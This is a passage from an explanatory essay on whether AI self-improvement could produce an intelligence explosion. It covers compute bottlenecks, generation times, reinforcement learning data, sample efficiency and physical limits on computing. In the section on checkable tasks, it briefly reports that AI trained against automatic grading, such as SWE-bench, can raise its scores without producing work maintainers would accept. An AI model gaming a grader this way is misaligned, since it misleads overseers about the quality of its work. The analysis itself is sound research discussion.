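The result relies on a very long extrapolation. The study's largest model had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in late 2024, has 671 billion. A small error in the measured trend would change the 352-fold figure a lot, and LSTMs might have done better with as much tuning as transformers received. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, Josephson reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In a model of 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain,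 while he puts the gain from the largest scale-dependent advances at 10- to 50-fold or more.

Developers short of chips might still turn to methods that work well at a smaller scale, and DeepSeek is a partial example. It had limited access to the best chips and trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important techniques also work best at large scale.

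### Could researchers manage with fewer or smaller experiments?

Many important ideas needed little computing power to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips, a type that large companies use by the tens of thousands. The published experiments behind the transformer ran on a single machine with eight older chips and used roughly 300 times less compute than a typical notable training run of 2023. An idea can therefore take little compute to discover even if most of its value appears at large scale. For example, a transformer clearly beats an LSTM even in small tests.

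Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, so the totals leave out failed attempts, and often the larger runs that later confirmed the idea still worked. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. The compute used to train notable models grew faster, about fourfold a year, so new ideas seem to have needed a shrinking fraction of a full-sized run.

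*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) argues, as one of its main points, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Progress should have slowed if it depended on those experiments, but it didn't. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been enormous a few years ago. This is a fair objection to relying on tiny experiments, but it still implies that researchers can find good ideas without full-sized tests.

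AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. Davidson expects them to have better ideas, design more informative tests, stop failing runs early and remove waste throughout the process. In a small survey he cites, eight human researchers in AI guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This argument assumes that AI researchers will have good research judgement, which current agents often lack.

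Better extrapolation or selection might also bring only a one-time gain. If researchers learn to use tests one-thousandth the size of a full run instead of one-hundredth, the same chips can run ten times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu show that such a fixed gain doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep increasing how much it learns from each unit of compute.

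More efficient algorithms might provide such a continuing gain. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the equation then double, so research effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ. Progress would keep accelerating whenever r was above 1, as it would without a shortage of compute.

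But greater efficiency helps only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. Better algorithms improve the company's best model as well as its test models. If researchers need tests that use a fixed fraction of the compute in a full training run, greater efficiency does not let them run more of those tests. The raw-compute and frontier-experiment versions of Whitfill and Wu's model differ on much the same point.

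Davidson also doubts that elasticities from other industries apply to AI research. If an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing applied, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. But such estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, not by thousands. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers far cleverer or faster-thinking. They are also higher over longer periods, because firms learn to reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI might do that in days or weeks. Finally, AI can improve in ways that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model.

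The ceilings in the table also apply only if labour and compute are about equally scarce today. A reader of Davidson's post imagined a company with today's chips but only one slow researcher. The same kind of calculation would imply that extra talent could never make that company more than about four times as fast, which is absurd, because real companies already progress much faster than that.

Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, so that a shortage of compute would matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. That may understate its early effect, because with 1,000 times the labour and equal weights, research effort rises only tenfold at an elasticity of 0.83, compared with 32-fold at 1. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year, and describes the analysis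 as quick and tentative.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as independent academics, say the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of compute would slow AI research. They think the main unknown is whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If so, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

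Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, but one that randomly varies labour as well as compute. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not be precise enough. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises research effort by 33% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, by 41% with an elasticity of 1 and by 46% with an elasticity of 2. Managers could hardly guess well enough to distinguish these gains. Multiplying labour by 100, which only AI labour makes affordable, would make the differences obvious, with gains of about twofold, tenfold and 30-fold.

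An AI company could settle the question by giving several teams the same number of chips for experiments and letting some teams use 100 times as much AI labour as the others. It would then try each team's best methods in a large training run, to check that gains found in small models also appear in large ones. A shortage of compute would be a severe limit if the teams with more AI labour produced only about twice the improvement, but not if they produced at least ten times as much and kept doing so as the easy ideas ran out.

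## How long each cycle of improvement takes

A company with plenty of chips would still have to wait for its training runs to finish. A model can't help design its successor until it exists, so self-improvement comes in rounds. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls the length of each round the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

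Jones's equation has no generation time, because every small gain speeds up research immediately. This matters a great deal when growth is fast. Suppose an AI's ability, A, starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A² a year. If each gain takes effect immediately, A becomes infinite after one year. If the gains take effect only at the end of each year, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than three million after five. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite.

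Larger gains would not change this. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

### Ord's theorem

For growth to be singular, then, rounds must shrink towards zero, and they must do so fast enough. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the ability it adds. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

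Σ T_n is finite, and Σ ΔA_n is infinite

A passes every level before some fixed date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

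Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord compares two imaginary processes. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four rounds, or just over two years, it has 620 digits. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. After four rounds A is about 3. Yet only the second process is singular, because its rounds take about 100 years in total, while the total for the first is infinite. Whether growth is singular can therefore be a poor guide to how fast A grows over any period people care about.

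### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, developed an early model of an explosion driven by faster computers in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this rate would rise in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Costs would therefore halve every two years once machines could do as much research as the human scientists. His equations reached infinity after less than five years in some cases and more than 20 in others, depending on spending. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still thought research capacity could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

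Ord uses a simpler version, in which AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they work twice as fast after the first doubling and need only one year for the next, six months for the one after that, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so the speed is infinite at the end of year 4.

By then the doublings would be unrealistically short. The twentieth would take two minutes, and in that time someone would have to design, make and install new chips. The table shows what happens if every doubling takes at least three months.

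| Doubling | Length with no minimum | Finished | Length with a three-month minimum | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | Year 2 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | Year 3 | 1 year | Year 3 |
| 3rd | 6 months | Year 3.5 | 6 months | Year 3.5 |
| 4th | 3 months | Year 3.75 | 3 months | Year 3.75 |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | Year 3.88 | 3 months | Year 4 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | Two minutes before year 4 | 3 months | Year 7.75 |

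With the minimum, computers have doubled in speed only five times by year 4, making them 32 times as fast as at the start. Growth is then exponential, with four doublings a year, or a 16-fold increase. This final rate depends heavily on the length of the minimum. If the minimum were a year, speed would only double each year, but if it were a month, speed would rise about 4,000-fold each year.

Growth can be singular even if the rounds don't halve in length each time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) also considered computers that do the research behind Moore's law. In his model, progress is exponential if the computers' speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but singular if it rises with the square of knowledge. Ord restates the result in terms of rounds. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds shrink too slowly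 for their total length to be finite. If the nth generation is n² times as fast and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take 3.3 years.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that in the continuous equation dx/dt = x^p, lowering p towards 1 only postpones the singularity, the point at which x becomes infinite. If x starts at 1 and t is in years, this happens after 10 years when p is 1.1 and after 100 years when p is 1.01. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was surprised by how little p had to exceed 1 to produce a singularity.

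### How long real rounds take

AI development contains many improvement loops, which Ord estimates take from seconds to decades. An agent can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Improving pretraining takes months. It could take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on today's chips.

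Pretraining is probably the most important of these for the next few years. According to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Training runs have tended to get longer, whereas singular growth would require them to get shorter. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected runs to stop lengthening at about nine months, around 2027.

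Longer training runs are not worthwhile because a company that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. If these improvements together multiply the productivity of a day of training by g each year, the best length for a run is 1/ln(g) years. By Epoch AI's figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length would be about six weeks. Faster progress would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their rounds, but only to the new best length.

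When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought made a rough central guess that AI software must double in efficiency five times before research goes twice as fast. One more doubling can be used to halve the training time, so the whole cycle becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five. Retraining then slows the acceleration by about a fifth. In an extreme case where a single doubling is enough to double the pace of research, retraining raises the number from one to two, which is a much larger slowdown.

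The delay is also larger if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity five months after full automation if the company can apply each improvement immediately. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely unless runs get shorter first or AI can improve a lot without retraining. The analysis is rough and assumes that companies can always finish a run sooner by using more chips. The simulations also reach infinity only because they set no minimum length for a round of improvement. Ord expects that there is a minimum. If so, progress would at some point stop accelerating so sharply, even if the simulations are right about the early months.

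### Why the fastest loops run out first

Ord doubts that an agent could escape these delays by rewriting its scaffold in seconds, because a scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. If the best possible scaffold would make a particular model three times as productive, and each rewrite took a minute and achieved a tenth of the remaining improvement, the agent would have 99% of the gain within 45 minutes. A new model might make another threefold gain possible, but the company would have to train it first. Rewriting scaffolds quickly would improve each generation of models, but it would bring the next generation sooner only if it helped with the slower work of developing it.

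The limit could be much higher than threefold. Scaffolds aren't the only improvements that don't require pretraining a new model. Others include training the existing model further and writing software that runs it more efficiently. Forethought thinks these might be large enough to allow a very fast intelligence explosion without retraining from scratch. Ord and Forethought therefore disagree mainly about how far a finished model can be improved, rather than about the mathematics, and neither has a measurement that would settle it.

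### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks an explosion might plausibly go through four phases:

1. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research, and rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. AI does all the research, and rounds can't get any shorter. Progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
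4. AI approaches some ceiling, and progress levels off.

For example, if each round of improvement takes a year and makes AI 50% better, its ability rises 1.5-fold a year. If AI shortens the rounds to a month and each still makes it 50% better, its ability rises about 130-fold a year.

The third phase depends on the assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain. If returns to research (r) are below 1, the percentage will fall and growth will be slower than exponential. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth will be linear. Progress might also stop well below any ultimate limit on intelligence. It could stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or at a lower level because the first AI in the chain had some flaw that its successors could not correct, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

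During the second phase, nobody could tell from the growth figures alone how the process would end. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, ability would be about 310 times as high after a year, but the growth would never become singular. The conditions for a singularity concern the whole future of the process, and fast growth in one period can make up for slow growth in another. A measured r above 1 is therefore some evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because a minimum generation time that companies could not reduce would be strong evidence against singular growth.

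### What goes to infinity

Whether AI progress looks explosive also depends on how people measure it. Suppose an AI has a 4% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, and this chance falls by one percentage point a year. Its 50% time horizon starts at 17 hours and rises to 23, 34 and then 69 hours over the next three years. After four years the AI stops making fatal mistakes, and its time horizon becomes infinite. A chart of its time horizon would show a singularity, even though its mistake rate fell by the same amount each year.

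Ord warns against reading METR's time horizons as a measure of intelligence for this reason. An infinite horizon would mean an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, however long they took. It could still be unable to learn from experience, need far more examples than a person does, or lack original ideas. Another AI could solve harder problems, or the same ones with much less computing power. Time horizons that double faster and faster are therefore weak evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

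A chess example has led to the opposite mistake, which is to underestimate progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a straight-line rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, pointed out on its blog that chess computers have received exponentially more computing power while their ratings have risen only in a straight line, and argued that there would be no intelligence explosion if designing AI were like chess.

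Singular growth, which reaches infinity on a particular date, is less sensitive to the choice of scale than growth that is merely faster than exponential, because the logarithm of the quantity also reaches infinity on that date. The exception is a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. Algorithmic efficiency has no maximum in the equations, but even unlimited efficiency might leave AI poor at work that nobody knows how to score.

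### Fast growth without a singularity

Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, reports that Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but Ord does not conclude that it would be safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as humans make in a decade. Solomonoff imagined a hundredfold speedup, and asked readers to picture relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. Neither speedup requires growth that becomes infinite in finite time, or even growth that keeps accelerating.

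Companies or governments could also set a minimum generation time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically, that a runaway process would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would total 12 weeks at 14 days each, or about a year and a half at 90 days each.

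The actual delay would be shorter still, because older models could keep doing research during each wait. But a fixed wait has more effect as rounds get shorter. A 14-day wait makes a three-month round about 15% longer and a one-day round 15 times as long.

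## Data, feedback and tasks whose results are hard to check

Shorter rounds of improvement help only if the AI learns something in each one. In mathematics, programming and games it can learn quickly, because a computer can check its work within seconds or minutes. In many other tasks, checking takes human judgement, and sometimes nobody knows for years whether a decision was right.

### Learning from checked answers

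Companies improve models on checkable problems through reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a small version with 48,000 mathematics problems. One step of such training works like this:

1. The computer draws 512 problems from the collection.
2. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, making 8,192 attempts.
3. A program scores every attempt, typically giving 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.
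4. The training procedure compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below.
5. The procedure adjusts the network to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, a model makes about 1.6 million attempts. An automatic checker grades them, so no person has to read them. A simpler method discards the failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way to turn computing power into good training data. The checker is essential because models trained repeatedly on their own unchecked output can get worse, a problem called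 model collapse.

The model must also succeed occasionally to learn. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed. At a 1% success rate the chance is 15%, and at one in 10,000 it is less than 0.2%. When every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Patel argues that this is why companies still buy huge numbers of worked examples from human experts.

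According to Naam, AI learns best where it can generate unlimited practice material, check it almost perfectly, and do both in software without waiting for people or the physical world. He expects superintelligence in such areas. He thinks it already exists in games and is arriving in formal mathematics, where AI has produced a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. He doesn't expect this to lead automatically to good judgement in other areas.

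### When there is no answer key

A business plan has no answer key, so companies use substitutes. One is a reward model, a second network that learns from many human preferences and scores whole responses. It can score almost any text, but it rewards what people like, which may differ from what works. *RLPR* (2025) describes another method, which uses the probability that the model itself assigns to a reference answer as the score. This method needs no checking program, but someone still has to supply the reference answer.

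Companies also pay experts to build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and scoring rules. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year. But companies can't immediately get more experts by spending more. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments, told Transformer that trying to go too fast would "just produce slop" (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

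Even automatic checks can miss much of what makes work good. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. An AI trained against such a grader could keep improving its score without writing more code that maintainers would accept.

### Whether skills carry over

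The lack of ways to check results would matter less if practice on checkable tasks also made AI better at everything else. There is some evidence that it does. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) points to DeepSeek-R1, a model that is very good at creative writing although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. But we can't tell from one model which part of its training made it good at writing.

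Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after this training in *Breaking Barriers*. Accuracy rose by about 2.9 points on the kinds of task each model was trained on and fell by about 3.2 points on others. They also trained three copies of a small model, each on a different kind of problem. Training on mathematics improved performance on code and vice versa, but neither reliably improved performance on law, finance or medicine.

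One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out knowledge a model already has. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that practice in other subjects improved models' performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from. Such practice helped little with logic puzzles, simulations and data tables, which are less common in that text.

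Cheng and colleagues looked for the same effect in how models solve problems. One model used an average of 3.24 different strategies across its attempts at a question before training, and 2.66 afterwards. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original's 16 attempts, though it might have appeared with more attempts. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better with one try but solved fewer problems than the originals when both had 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the original rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Training can therefore extend what a model can do, but often it mainly makes the model more consistent. Its effect on other subjects also varied: when two models practised on identical problems, one improved and the other got worse on many other tasks.

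Yin, Fu and colleagues made the clearest comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained each copy of one small model on 5,000 problems or requests, changing only the material and the source of the score.

| Training | Mathematics test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with an automatic checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
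| Open-ended requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Mathematics practice clearly improved conversation, but only about half as much as practice on open-ended requests did. Another model that had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%, so more such practice would probably not close the gap. Practice on open-ended requests improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did.

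The experiments by Hu, Cheng and Yin used models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may transfer skills better. Their tests also scored each answer as soon as it was finished. In Yin's conversation test, another language model judged the answers, so a high score showed that an answer read well, not that anyone had followed the advice and benefited. None of the experiments tested whether practice at mathematics helps with work whose outcome arrives months later.

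### How much data people and models need

If skills don't carry over well, AI needs data for each new one. People are far more sample-efficient than current models, meaning they need much less data to reach a given level of skill.

Children hear at most 30–40 million words by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), and fewer than 100 million by 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Patel estimates that people take in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words or pieces of words. A model trained on 20 trillion takes in about 100,000 times as many as a person does. At 30,000 words a day, a person would need about 730 years to hear GPT-2's training data and about 821,000 years to hear that of a small Llama model from 2024,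 according to *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025).

The gap extends beyond language. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data to train their driving systems, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience of the physical world.

Children also get better at learning as they go. Frank studied vocabulary records for 1,841 children and fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. When Frank trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to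 children, κ stayed around 1. The children's figures rely on parents' reports. They also partly reflect brain growth and improving speech, so they don't isolate a learning method that engineers could copy.

One objection is that evolution gave people a head start equivalent to a model's training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store what a leading model learns, which takes up terabytes. Evolution more likely gave people a good way of learning. Another objection is that children also learn from sight, hearing and touch, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people lack much of that input and are just as intelligent.

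Bigger models would not close the gap either. In the best-known formula, a model's error is a fixed minimum plus one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as its data grow. In a well-balanced model, the two terms are similar in size. An infinitely large model would reduce the first term to zero, so the second could roughly double without increasing the error. Patel calculates that this would cut the data required only about tenfold.

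Poor sample efficiency may not matter much for common work, because a company can train a model on a task at enormous expense and then use the result in billions of conversations. Poor sample efficiency matters more for rare tasks and for anything an AI must learn on the job. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from experience.

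### Results that take months or years

For many tasks the useful data don't exist yet. A programming agent with a one-minute test can revise its work 1,440 times a day. Researchers who want to know whether a treatment improves survival after five years must wait five years, however many patients take part. They can run many trials at once, but then none can build on another's results. A clever AI could design better trials and avoid hopeless ones, but if the existing evidence supports two drugs equally well, more thinking can't show which one works.

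Management has the same problem, and its results are also harder to interpret. A company may succeed because of a decision, in spite of it, or because a competitor failed. Reed adds that the outcome depends on what customers and rivals want, which they may reveal only when they have to choose. A simulator can't include those choices before people make them.

He also points out that most writing about work doesn't record how anyone did it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. Learning to run a company from business books is more like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Much of the knowledge needed in laboratories and factories was never written down. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their job, an AI company would need months of recordings before it could begin, and its first attempt to use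 them would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

Reed's argument relies mostly on analogies, and it applies more strongly to surpassing people than to matching them. An experienced manager or surgeon learned from one career, so in principle an AI could reach that level with a career's worth of experience. To become much better than any person, it might need results from things nobody has tried.

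### Whether AI could find a better way to learn

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the best case against a long delay. It argues that current methods need too much data, but predicts that automated researchers will invent a method at least as efficient as human learning, which shows that such efficiency is possible. AI would then need no more examples of a job than a person does. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each to learn from.

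The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same learning method produced networks that mastered each game. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Researchers could develop a method on programming and mathematics, test it on unfamiliar games and accounting software, and keep refining it until it worked on all of them. They would then check it on a few real-world tasks.

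Some early evidence supports this. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes a 2026 experiment with two small models that started from nothing. One wrote short programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the sequences. The more the second model trained on this artificial data, the better it predicted real text, images, music and DNA. General learning ability can therefore come partly from artificial data, though the researchers stress that the method can't teach facts about the world.

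Sceptics doubt that artificial tasks are varied enough. Reed asks how researchers could tell which learning method was best without real problems to test the methods on. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. AlphaZero's success at chess and Go also doesn't show that a method could learn from slow, ambiguous results, because both games have exact rules and a clear winner.

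Forethought expects two slowdowns. Once AI surpasses the best people, it can't improve its training data by copying experts and must create better examples. It will also invent techniques that no textbook covers, and may at first use them less well than the old ones. Forethought argues that these slowdowns would be similar at every stage and so would not stop acceleration. If successive improvements would have taken 12, six and three months, and each takes 50% longer, they will take 18, nine and four and a half months. This argument works only if the proportional slowdown stays constant. If the second step took twice as long as expected and the third four times as long, each would take 12 months.

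Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. It guesses that AI could do most of the work in competitive industries within a year after the explosion, although many companies now refuse to let AI developers train on their data. It also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. In that case, the lack of data would delay the start of an explosion more than it slowed the explosion itself.

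### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI might become extremely good at AI research well before it is good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so self-improvement could speed up even if AI remained poor at management or medicine.

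In the notation of Jones's equation, with AI doing all the research, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if λ − β is above zero. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

λ − β + s > 0

Here s measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If s is negative, each new gain in efficiency helps less outside AI research. For example, algorithmic efficiency might double in 12 months, then in six, then in three. If those doublings raised broad capabilities by 20%, 10% and 5%, they would keep growing at about 20% a year while AI research kept accelerating.

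Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely of the two in the near term. It could also include mathematics and much of programming, where results are easy to check. AI might then solve old mathematical problems and design new materials on computers, while progress in messier work remains slow. The mixed results on whether skills carry over are consistent with this. But narrow progress could suddenly become broad if an AI trying only to raise its test scores discovered a highly efficient way to learn on the job.

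### Growth spurts

Progress in AI research might also speed up only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which can happen when AI improves one necessary part of the work but not another. For example, if training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second, training will still need at least 50 units.

| Efficiency of the second process | Total computing power | Overall efficiency |
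|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 times |
| No limit | 50 | 2 times |

This is Amdahl's law applied to computing power instead of researchers' time. The first doubling of the second process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by a third, but going from 10 to 100 times its original efficiency adds only about 9%. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the first process too.

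A spurt can also end because a process is already close to its limit. If software uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect software could only double the speed. Other methods have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test. METR's estimated doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress could therefore be temporary or the start of a longer acceleration. To tell which, an outsider would need to know which parts of the work AI had sped up and how much further each could improve, as well as the overall rate.

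## Physical limits on computing

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) argues that self-improvement cannot continue endlessly, because software needs hardware for memory, communication and processing, and physics limits what any hardware can do. This argument is sound, but it leaves open how far away the limit is. Some limits apply to every possible computer and are enormously far away, while others come from today's chips, networks and factories and could slow AI within 20 years.

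### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information produces heat. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever its value was before. The laws of physics preserve information, so the old value has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, the surroundings warm up. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

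E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this gives

E = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre, could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Cooling the computer doesn't help, because pumping the heat back into a warm room takes at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

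To compare real machines with this minimum, we need to know how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) argues that multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into eight, and so erases at least eight. Intermediate steps erase a few more, bringing the total to about ten. The same reasoning gives about 20 bits for multiplying 16-bit numbers.

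| | Energy per operation | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum | 6 × 10^-20 joules | 20 erased bits at 300 kelvin |
| Human brain | 2 × 10^-14 joules | 20 watts, 10^15 operations a second |
| H100 chip | 7 × 10^-13 joules | 700 watts, 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers |

The H100, a 2022 chip, uses about 12 million times the minimum energy per operation. It uses about 35 times as much energy per operation as the brain, if Cotra's guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second is right.

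The brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on 20 watts, so no law of physics rules out AGI. *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, a blog post by an electrical engineer, contrasts the brain's 20 watts with data centres that use gigawatts, and suggests that AI may be hitting fundamental physical limits. But a gigawatt data centre holds a huge number of chips and does far more than one brain's work. Much of the 35-fold gap in energy per operation between an H100 and the brain may come from the chip's greater precision. Estimates of the brain's precision are around four bits, and the energy for a multiplication rises roughly with the square of the number of bits. On that basis, a 4-bit operation on an H100 would take only about twice as much energy as one in the brain. If the brain does only 10^13 operations a second, the chip is already more efficient.

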